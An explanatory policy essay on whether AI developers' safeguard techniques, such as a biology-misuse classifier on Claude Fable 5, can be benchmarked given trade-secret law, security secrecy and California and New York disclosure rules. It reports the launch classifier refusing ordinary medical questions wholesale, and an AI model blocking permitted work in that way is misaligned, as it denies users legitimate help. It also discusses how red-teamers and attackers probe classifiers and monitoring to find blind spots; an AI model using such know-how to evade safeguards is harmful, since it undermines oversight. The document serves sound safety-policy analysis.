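# Confidentiality of AI safeguard techniques and the sharing of good practice among developers

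## What a safeguard benchmark needs others to know

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance, or the harm, of an AI system's misuse, theft or misbehaviour. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run many safeguards at once: software that stops dangerous requests, staff who look for abusive accounts, encryption that keeps thieves away from the model itself. Outsiders know a good deal about some of these and close to nothing about others. The gap matters once somebody has to decide whether a given developer is doing enough, because the obvious test is what other developers do. "Benchmark" here means an agreed reference of that sort, against which people judge a developer's safeguards. (In AI the word more often means a test of a model's abilities.)

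### One classifier among many safeguards

Twelve companies have published safety policies for their strongest models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey from a non-profit that evaluates such models. The policies commit them to information security, safeguards on deployed models and accountability practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, classifies safeguards for biology in more detail in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* lists the taxonomy's five classes as capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and ecosystem safeguards. In order, these roughly mean keeping dangerous abilities out of the model, training it to refuse, watching what goes in and out, checking who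 the users are, and guarding the world outside the model, for instance where laboratories order DNA.

The running example in this account is a safeguard that combines detection and intervention. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it works. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks for requests in a safeguarded area of biology and for harmful output. When it flags either, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, and the user sees a "fallback". To build the classifier, Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. They develop training data from those rules, train the classifier on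 it, and check what it catches and what it lets through.

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5. Its own assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor significant help, and it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 in its own testing. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

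Developers use other safeguards alongside this one. Anthropic also searches for abuse across its services. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company found misuse by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups between December 2025 and August 2026, and blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily. Developers can also control who gets access to what. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme that the company set up in partnership with the US government for Fable 5's successor. These safeguards do little if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief can run the stolen copy without a classifier. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation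 and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the measures OpenAI took for GPT-6 Astra.

### ALARP and relevant good practice

British safety law has a long-standing test of whether a firm has done enough. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test that safety specialists also call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had defined "reasonably practicable" in a 1949 coal mining case. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, tells its staff that spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but that spending £1m to prevent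 an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. There is no formula for how far it must do so before it is grossly disproportionate, though HSE holds that the multiple should grow with the risk. A firm cannot omit a required measure because it is unable to pay for it.

Inspectors seldom do that calculation. HSE probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with relevant good practice, meaning controls that the regulator has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law" when a firm applies them properly to a case of that kind. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats good practice as a minimum. A firm must follow it or show that another approach controls the risk at least as well, and may have to go further where an accident could harm large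 numbers of people. Good practice in this sense is a lower standard than "best practice", which usually means something above the legal minimum. A high standard that a few employers have adopted does not bind others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and one of HSE's conditions for recognition is that the practice can be clearly specified.

Applying any of this to frontier AI is a proposal, and it has come from researchers. The 1974 Act makes the test binding in British workplaces, including the nuclear industry, where the UK government says operators usually meet it by applying established good practice. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) offered ALARP as a "third way" between the European Commission's draft, which would have had developers reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible". *Clear, Compelling Arguments*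 (2026) brings ALARP into safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer tries to show that a system is safe enough. Developers mostly work differently. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they tie safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra protection, and many also measure "marginal risk" against baselines that differ from firm to firm. Thresholds determine when a developer should act. To decide how much protection is enough, a developer applying relevant good practice would look at what competent peers do, so somebody has to know what that is.

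### Five levels of detail, four audiences

Disclosure comes in degrees. A developer can reveal that a safeguard exists, its type, its measured performance, its design, or its operating settings, and each step gives away more than the one before. The Fable 5 classifier looks like this:

| Level of detail | What it covers for the Fable 5 classifier | What Anthropic's August post gives |
|---|---|---|
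| Existence | Something blocks biology requests | All of it |
| Type | A smaller AI system that reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model | All of it |
| Measured performance | How often it stops harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones | About 85% fewer fallbacks than before; no miss rate |
| Design | The constitution, the training data, the structure of the classifier | A general description; no text of the constitution |
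| Operating settings | The score at which it fires, the width of its safety margin | A diagram without numbers |

The design row is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Anthropic's researchers have published a good deal about classifiers of this family. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system. First, a linear probe screens every exchange by running a statistical check on the model's internal activity as it writes. This takes very little compute. Anything suspicious then goes to a combination of the probe and a separate classifier model. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The August post leaves open whether Fable 5 runs this system, so a competitor has a published design but doesn't know whether it is the one in use.

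Developers can also disclose settings in part. For the earlier systems in their study, Cunningham and colleagues give a calibration target, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat (a public collection of chatbot conversations), but withhold the score that achieves it.

A developer also chooses which of four audiences receive this information: its own staff, regulators and independent assessors, other developers, and the public. It could show its constitution to a government institute, give other developers a summary of the design and tell the public only the error rates. The industry has already divided at least one kind of information by audience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers for test results, starting with what the public should get. Publication reaches all four audiences at once, along with anyone who wants to defeat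 the safeguard.

### What people do with a benchmark

To compare how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect against biological misuse, a regulator needs measured performance from both and, in principle, nothing about how either system works. The published figures cannot be compared because each company measures against its own earlier system. Anthropic's 85% is an improvement on its classifier before the update, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds to challenging requests more safely than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's method, reported that the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38%, but this was measured on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service, so other developers cannot rerun the test. A figure on WildChat is better because any developer could produce one.

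A fair comparison also has to count both harmful requests that get through and harmless ones that are blocked, because a classifier that never flags anything makes no errors on harmless questions. Outsiders can measure some of this themselves. *BioTIER* (2026) attempts to do so with a refusal test for biology, but notes that most frontier firms' biosecurity evaluations are proprietary.

Checking a claim requires more information, as the case of Fable 5 illustrates. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in its original, wide-line form on eight sets of medical questions. It refused a substantial share of the questions in six sets, from 8.0% up to 99.4% (1,115 of 1,122) in a set about diagnosing rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of those questions. Much of the refused material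 was ordinary, such as exam questions in basic science and the symptoms of inherited metabolic disorders. Anthropic's release documents had said that refused queries pass to another Claude model, yet in all 1,945 refusals the system reported Fable 5 as the model responding.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier was firing far outside its stated scope or some undisclosed mechanism was at work. Another possible explanation is that they used the programming interface, where the fallback may not work as it does in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic later described the launch classifier as deliberately broad, which makes over-firing more likely, though this is the company's own account. Measuring performance exposed the discrepancy, but to explain it the team would have needed the safeguard's design or an assessor who had seen it.

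A firm judged against a benchmark must also be able to contest it. To claim that its own method works equally well, it needs the benchmark's measured performance. To claim that the practice does not suit its case, it also needs to know what the safeguard covers, what sort of model it was used on, and what sort of attacker it is meant to stop. A developer that mainly serves hospitals, for example, might fairly object that Fable 5's launch classifier is too broad for its own products, and it could respond to the reasons Anthropic has given for that breadth. But an argument about exactly where harmless medicine ends and dual-use biology begins would depend on the wording of the constitution, which a critic who has only the results cannot examine.

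To copy a safeguard method, other developers need its design. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) shows what a public design makes possible. Eighteen months after the first paper on constitutional classifiers, it presented one with open weights, which anyone can download, and included an example constitution that lists harmless subjects such as chemistry education, the history of chemical weapons and the reporting of wars. Publishing a design also affects which safeguards count as reasonably practicable under ALARP. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost of a sturdier successor more than fortyfold. A developer that could once reasonably argue that classifiers cost too much now has a much weaker case, provided it can find out how the cheaper version works.

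A safeguard's operating settings add little for a developer copying it in good faith. A probe reads the internals of one particular model, and its firing threshold depends on the original developer's traffic, so a second developer has to train and calibrate its own probe anyway.

### The argument

Put briefly, the difficulty is this:

1. A benchmark must be knowable by those it judges.
2. Many safeguard methods are not knowable by other developers.
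3. So those methods cannot serve as a benchmark.

The conclusion follows only if "knowable" means the same thing in both premises, which there is reason to doubt. The first premise is hard to deny if "knowable" refers to measured performance, since no firm can aim at a standard of protection it doesn't know. The second is most plausible if it refers to design and settings. Someone could therefore accept that every developer must know how well the leading classifier works but deny that every developer must know how it works.

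It also matters who has this knowledge. An assessor who has seen several firms' designs might tell one of them that its classifier falls short, without saying whose is better or why. That would be enough for a comparison and perhaps for checking a claim, but the firm would struggle to contest the verdict and would have nothing to copy. The second premise depends on whether the methods are private for profit, for security or because the details would help people do harm, and on how much of a safeguard each of those reasons covers. The discussion below tests both premises, beginning with trade secret law.

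## Trade secrecy and what the law lets developers withhold

A developer that keeps a safeguard private for commercial reasons often calls it a trade secret, because the label brings legal rights. The holder can sue people who steal the information, leak it in breach of a duty, or knowingly use a stolen copy. Those rights are narrower than a patent's, since anyone who works out the same method independently may use it.

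### The American and European definitions

The American definition is in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), as the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended it in 2016. It extends to all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, so hardly anything about a safeguard falls outside it by type. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, divides the test into three elements:

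- The information is secret, meaning that people who could profit from it neither generally know it nor can easily find it out by proper means.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

The 2016 amendment changed the test for a trade secret from whether "the public" knows the information to whether "another person who can obtain economic value" from it does. A filtering technique that almost no member of the public has heard of is therefore not a trade secret if engineers at rival laboratories all know it.

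The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets much the same three requirements. Secrecy depends on what is known in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information, and a collection can be secret "as a body" even if each item in it is public. The Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) interpret commercial value broadly, to include information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete.

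The recitals exclude trivial information and the skills that employees gain in the normal course of a job. A safety engineer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may therefore take a general understanding of how to build classifiers, but not the training data. The line is hard to draw in practice, because under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can still be trade secrets.

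### Five things a developer might withhold

The table applies these definitions to five items that a developer might hold about a classifier like Fable 5's. A red-team result, in the fourth row, is a finding from people the developer asked to attack its own system. A court might classify some of the items differently. The table omits the requirement of reasonable measures because meeting it depends more on the firm's conduct, such as using passwords and confidentiality agreements, than on the item.

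| Item | Is it secret? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Likely a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Yes, unless the firm releases them | Yes, if a rival could run the classifier on its own model | Yes |
| Classifier training data | Yes, as a collection | Yes, it saves a rival the work of writing and checking examples | Yes |
| False-refusal rate | Only on private traffic | Doubtful | Usually not |
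| Red-team result | Until somebody else finds the same weakness | More for the method of attack than for the score | Depends on the detail |
| Incident timeline | Victims may know much of it | Mostly to the firm's reputation | Seldom |

Even the first row has an exception. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so its weights would be almost useless to a rival, whereas a separate classifier that reads text could work for another company with little change. The firm may still want to hide the probe from attackers, but for security rather than commercial reasons.

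A customer can measure false refusals by sending harmless questions and counting the refusals, as Okonkwo and colleagues did with Fable 5. Both legal systems generally allow this. American law excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", and the Directive treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire a secret. A contract can remove that freedom, however, and a developer's terms of service might forbid such tests. Outsiders would find it harder to learn the rate on the firm's own traffic. A firm with a poor rate could argue that the Directive's broad account of value covers the figure, because publishing it would hurt sales. I doubt this argument would succeed, because the recitals also require a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and hiding a product's faults from its buyers is a weak one.

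A red-team result contains a score and a method. The number of successful attacks alone gives a competitor little to build with, but a description of the attacks arguably has commercial value because it shows which defences failed and so saves the competitor from trying them.

The incident timeline is the weakest candidate for trade secret protection, because knowing when a company noticed an intrusion helps nobody make a competing product. A firm that sued over a leaked timeline could also lose, since the Directive requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who acted to protect the public interest by revealing misconduct or illegal activity.

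Trade secret status gives a firm a legal remedy against people who steal or leak an item, but does not make the firm immune from regulators. The Directive does not affect national or EU rules that require holders to disclose trade secrets to the public or to the authorities for reasons of public interest.

### The commercial argument for secrecy

The commercial case for withholding safeguards has two premises and a conclusion:

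1. A better safeguard gives its developer an advantage over rivals.
2. Disclosing how the safeguard works destroys the advantage.
3. So the developer is justified in keeping it secret.

Some safeguards do give their developer a commercial advantage, mainly because false refusals cost money. A hospital that ran into Fable 5's refusals of ordinary medical questions would have had a good reason to change supplier. A company that already had a precise classifier could also have released its model without having to choose, as Anthropic did, between a broad classifier and a delay. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe also lower running costs, because they use less computing power on every conversation. In *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, Maienza argues that the competitive edge of AI systems often lies more in how developers train them than in the source code, so developers increasingly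 rely on trade secrets alongside patents or instead of them.

Customers notice when a question is wrongly refused, but they never see the weapons request that a classifier missed. A safeguard's commercial advantage therefore comes mostly from precision and low cost. Catching more harm brings a much smaller advantage, as does work such as finding the accounts of spyware vendors, which wins few customers. When a safeguard mainly benefits people who aren't customers, its developer loses little commercially by explaining it.

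The second premise depends on how quickly rivals can imitate. HaloGuard's open version of Anthropic's method came eighteen months after the original, though others may have copied it sooner without saying so. Anthropic still published the design of a cheaper successor, so it presumably expected to gain more from publication than it lost. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a firm will first publish what it loses least by disclosing, and Anthropic has not published the constitution behind Fable 5's classifier.

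The advantage also fades over time. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's launch classifier in about two months, and a rival that obtained the retired version today would learn little of commercial use. A developer could wait several months to publish a design and keep most of its lead. Disclosure to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement needn't reduce that lead at all. The second premise is strongest for immediate disclosure of design and training data to competitors, whether directly or through publication.

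Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. They show only that the developer would lose something by disclosing, and other people might gain more. The Directive protects trade secrets because firms invest in knowledge when they can expect a return on it. Its recitals add that the remedies should not jeopardise the public interest, and give public safety as the first example.

Developers also have some self-interested reason to share safeguard techniques. If a rival's model helped somebody carry out a biological attack, legislators and customers would probably turn against the whole industry, including careful firms. Each developer therefore has some reason to want the weakest safeguards in the industry to improve, although a small scandal may send the rival's customers to a competitor. But a firm that shares a method gives up its own lead, while every firm benefits from a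 safer industry. Left to themselves, developers will probably share less than would be best for them as a group.

### Safety research that stays inside the laboratory

Outsiders cannot count the safety studies that laboratories leave unpublished, so apart from the proprietary biosecurity evaluations already mentioned, the evidence about this research is indirect. In the findings that open California's 2025 AI transparency law, the legislature observed that companies research the effects of their technology internally and that access to information about what frontier models can do would benefit public trust. It also found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

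That law, Senate Bill 53, also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, such as the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They send a summary of each assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The company keeps the full assessment, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law, so the public sees neither.

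None of this shows how many finished studies laboratories withhold, or why. Competition is one plausible reason. A laboratory may also leave a study unpublished because nobody had time to write it up or because the communications staff expected bad headlines, and neither reason makes a result a trade secret.

### What California and New York let developers redact

California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, sets out two kinds of document that developers must publish (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws). A "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, including its mitigations and the security of its unreleased weights. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large one must include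 summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

The redaction clause covers both documents. A developer may remove what is "necessary to protect" its "trade secrets", its "cybersecurity", "public safety" or "the national security of the United States", and whatever it must omit to comply with federal or state law. The clause does not distinguish trade secrets from the other grounds. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, presumably so that an investigator could demand it later. The clause does not require the developer to send that text to anyone or to get approval before redacting.

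New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The December version gave the state more information than the amended text does. It required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But it also let developers redact more from the public copy. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists employee and customer privacy among the grounds, along with "confidential information", which can cover a good deal that would not qualify as a trade secret.

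The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's grounds for redaction almost word for word, and its redaction clause has the same five-year retention duty in place of the duty to give authorities access. The publication duties differ in a way that may matter, because California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A developer that states only the type of its safeguard would find that harder to defend in New York, where the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

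Other American proposals go further. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that several bills in Congress would impose federal duties, though none has become law.

### What a reader can learn about Fable 5

Anthropic's published account of Fable 5 shows that the redaction clause may have little effect. The account describes the type of safeguard, the subjects that trigger it and why it was so broad at launch, but not its miss rate, the rules in its constitution or whether it uses the published probe design. Nor does it explain the discrepancy that Okonkwo and colleagues found.

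The constitution's text could be withheld as a trade secret or for public safety. It is harder to find a ground for withholding the miss rate, since a measurement like this has little value to a competitor, though a company might say that publishing it encourages attackers. But the duty to describe and justify applies to redactions, and a transparency report needs only "summaries" of the assessments and their results. On the plain wording, a developer that leaves the miss rate out of its summary has redacted nothing and has nothing to justify. The reader therefore can't tell whether Anthropic measured the rate and withheld it and, if so, why.

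Changes to a safeguard create a second gap. The developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Fable 5's classifier is a separate, smaller system. A company could retrain such a classifier, and so change who gets help with what, without changing the main model. Anthropic told the public about its August change, but it is unclear whether the law required it to.

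### Secrecy in the EU's rules

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, on confidentiality, limits what regulators may pass on from the information they already hold. It does not list what developers may leave out of public documents. Under Recital 167, everyone who applies the Act should protect "intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets", as well as public and national security and the Act's effective implementation.

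Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises this arrangement on the grounds that a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and the claim alone is often enough to obstruct access, while the authority may disclose only what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define. The criticism is persuasive about disclosure to the public or to other developers, because an authority that fears a lawsuit will probably stay silent. It is less persuasive about the authority's own access. The Trade Secrets Directive does not override duties to inform regulators, so a claim of secrecy might delay an inspection but should not defeat a clear legal duty to hand over information.

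Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The chapter requires a developer's framework to include a "high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures" (quoted in METR, 2025). A developer could probably meet this requirement by naming the type of each safeguard, without disclosing its full design. Under the chapter, signatories also recognise that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk "while ensuring proportionate protection of sensitive information" (European Commission, 2025). That wording leaves room for developers to tell other developers or researchers more than they tell the public.

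### Access despite secrecy in chemical plants

American chemical regulation first considers who needs the information. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issued the process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, for plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals such as chlorine. Chemical companies have many trade secrets, which the rule defines as confidential information, such as a formula or process, that gives an employer the chance of an advantage over competitors "who do not know or use it".

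Paragraph (p) of the rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the employer to give certain people all the information they need "without regard to possible trade secret status". They include those who compile the safety information, help analyse the hazards, write the operating procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies, or audit compliance. Some of these people work for other companies. For example, the team investigating an accident that involved a contractor's work must include one of the contractor's employees. The employer may make the people who receive the information sign confidentiality agreements first. Employees and their representatives also have access to trade secrets in the hazard analysis, under a separate set of procedures.

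For Fable 5, a similar rule would give the constitution, the training data and the miss rate to the people who test the classifier, its auditors and anyone investigating a failure. The transparency duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act include no such right. The rule would not have helped OpenAI, or Okonkwo and colleagues, who were outside researchers with no role in running the system. It lets safety staff work with a company's secrets but does not help companies share good methods with each other.

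Chemical plants manage that second task through published codes. Inspections and tests of equipment must follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and OSHA's guidance points to codes from bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and to technical reports from engineering societies. A company can keep its reaction recipe secret while an inspector compares its pressure vessels with a public standard, because the recipe is separate from the vessels. In frontier AI, the protective equipment overlaps with the trade secrets, because a safeguard classifier's constitution and training data are among the things a rival would most like to copy.

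## When publishing a safeguard helps attackers

Nobody tries to outwit a pressure vessel, so engineers lose nothing by publishing the code for building one. Safeguards against misuse and theft do have opponents, and some of them read technical papers. Security secrecy means withholding information because disclosing it would make the safeguard itself weaker. A developer with this reason is worried about attackers, whereas a developer guarding a trade secret is worried about rivals. (Some safeguard data would be dangerous to read even if nobody ever attacked the safeguard, which is a separate reason for keeping it back.)

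Security and competitive reasons for keeping a safeguard confidential often don't apply to the same technique. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, called them the "security motive" and the "competitive motive" in a 2006 article. He treated them as largely independent, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Publishing a cheaper way to run classifiers would help rivals a great deal and attackers very little, whereas publishing the signals that Anthropic's investigators use to find spyware vendors would immediately help those vendors but hardly help rivals. A developer that cites security as its reason for withholding a technique should therefore be able to say what kind of attack publishing it would make easier.

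### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In modern encryption the key is a long random number that turns scrambled text back into readable text. The method can be entirely public, and cryptographers trust a method more once many experts have publicly tried to break it and failed.

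*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), explains that the principle calls for care about which secrets a system relies on, though people sometimes quote it as if it condemned all secrets. Keys make better secrets than designs for two reasons. Users can have different keys at different times and places, so one leak does limited damage. And if a computer picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how long it would take to guess, while nobody can predict how hard a design is to guess. But a navy moving a troopship across an ocean has no key to rely on, so it has to hide the route.

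Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is easiest to apply to model weights, because protecting them involves real keys. A developer can encrypt its checkpoints with a public algorithm, guard the encryption keys and change staff passwords whenever it likes. It would lose very little by publishing that it does all this. Publishing other details, such as which employees can reach the weights or where the network alarms are, would help an attacker more, because the developer can change them only slowly and at some cost.

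A classifier has no exact equivalent of a cipher's key. The firing threshold is secret and easy to change, but an attacker doesn't need to know it, because the system's response shows whether a request got through. The classifier's weights are a closer match, since outsiders can't read them and the developer can replace them by retraining. But changing a cipher's key makes the old key useless, whereas a classifier retrained on the same constitution will probably have many of the same blind spots, so an attack that worked before retraining may still work afterward.

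No one can calculate how many attempts a classifier will withstand. Developers have to estimate it by asking people to attack, so the estimate depends on the attackers' skill. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against a two-stage system the team built during the work, no attack by participants in Anthropic's bounty programme obtained answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then did so, using substantial effort and automated tools, a result that could not have been predicted from the programme's own figures.

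Monitoring has something closer to a key in the rules that flag an account for investigation. Analysts can rewrite those rules in an afternoon and use different ones for fraud and for bioweapons. But the rules aren't random, so an experienced criminal might guess some of them, and a firm that relies on them is partly relying on a secret design. It may have no alternative, because if a developer published every sign it uses to detect propaganda networks, their operators would stop showing those signs.

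### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire's main work on the subject came out in 2004 and began from two slogans that cannot both be right in every case. Programmers say that there is "no security through obscurity", and wartime posters said that "loose lips sink ships". His model asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and, separately, how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* gives the names of the four resulting cases, which fit together like this:

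| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Openness is the right policy in the open source case and secrecy in the military one. In the information sharing case, disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, so it would be best to tell only the defenders. Swire thought disclosure helps defence most when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command that can make them adopt a fix. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A developer could list the other leading companies and write to them, but nobody can order those companies to use what they learn, and smaller firms and people who run open models are too numerous to write to.

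How much attackers gain from a published safeguard depends largely on the kind of attack. Swire (2001), in an early draft titled *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrated this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against a trespasser who comes once, but badly if trespassers come every night, see where others fell and tell their friends. The owner can recover the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, so that each night's attack is again like a first attack. For any safeguard, it therefore matters how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, and how quickly the defender can change it.

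Attackers will learn much about a classifier on a public AI service whether or not its developer publishes, because anyone with an account can try repeatedly and learn from the results. Fable 5 users even see when a fallback has happened. Secrecy about the general design therefore only delays attackers somewhat. The developer can adapt, however. Anthropic's 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers presents updates to the constitution as a way to respond rapidly to new threats, and the company rewrote Fable 5's within about two months of launch.

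Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, thought this way of counting attacks was confused. He told Swire in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) that security researchers attack a program by analysing it on their own machines, where they can rewind it as often as they like, and that this has little in common with attacking somebody's live system. He admitted that web applications were one of the few exceptions, because the researcher has to study a program that runs on someone else's computer.

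A hosted AI system is an exception of the same kind, so Aitel's objection makes the model more precise. Every attack on Claude passes through Anthropic's servers, where the company may notice it. Publishing a description of the classifier doesn't change that, but publishing its weights would let an attacker test attacks unobserved and then use one that works the first time. Attackers can already do this with open classifiers such as HaloGuard, so a company that deploys one should probably retrain it on its own data or add another safeguard behind it.

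Swire's argument for secrecy is strongest for monitoring. A hidden camera can film attackers without their noticing, whereas anyone who falls into a pit learns where it is. A spyware vendor whose account Anthropic closes knows that it was detected but not how. The defender can still reveal the source by using the information. If a property owner posts a photograph of trespassers, the trespassers can work out from the angle where the camera was. A published misuse report carries the same risk when it explains how the developer found an account, and the developer can avoid most of that risk by describing what the account was doing instead. Swire's historical example is the Zimmermann telegram, a German message from the First World War that British intelligence had decoded and wanted the United States to see. The British made the leak look as if it came from inside the Mexican government, and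 so kept their ability to read German messages.

Estimating how much attackers learn is hard. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, complained that Swire had made it look too easy, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment and named surveillance as the one clear area, because the whole contest there is over keeping sources and methods secret. His 2001 draft allowed that people might want openness about surveillance for reasons other than security. Monitoring AI accounts can involve reading what customers write, and customers have a fair claim to know that this happens, even if nobody tells them what triggers it.

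Theft of model weights is different again, because a thief has to succeed only once and the developer cannot take the copy back. The attacker can easily test the outer defences, for example by trying to trick employees into giving up passwords, but cannot rehearse the whole theft. Swire gave the electricity grid as another example. An attacker might need to knock out several control centres in a particular order and would discover the right order only during the real attack. Hidden traps work well in such systems. He also warned that a defender facing a determined and well-resourced enemy, such as a state at war, should assume that the enemy knows of any flaw. A developer that fears foreign intelligence services can keep its network layout private, but should still design its security as if they had a copy.

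### What followed when Anthropic published

The most often cited evidence about disclosure concerns software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has similarly argued that publishing flaws and working exploits to force a fix often damages security for the wider population, but also that vendors should not rely on secrecy as their primary protection.

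Publishing a safeguard's design helps defenders build one and leaves attackers to find its flaws themselves, whereas publishing a flaw shows attackers where to strike and mostly helps defenders repair it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed their conclusions from debates about software vulnerabilities, where disclosure often favours defence, and that the same cannot be assumed for AI research. They thought the balance depended on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would discover the knowledge anyway.

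Anthropic's classifiers are a more direct case. In February 2025 Anthropic published the method and reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. An updated version that needed less compute and refused fewer harmless requests held up about as well in tests on synthetic data. Anthropic then found new weaknesses in the published design through further testing, partly because the design judged the model's answers separately from the questions. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published those weaknesses along with a replacement that reads the question and answer together.

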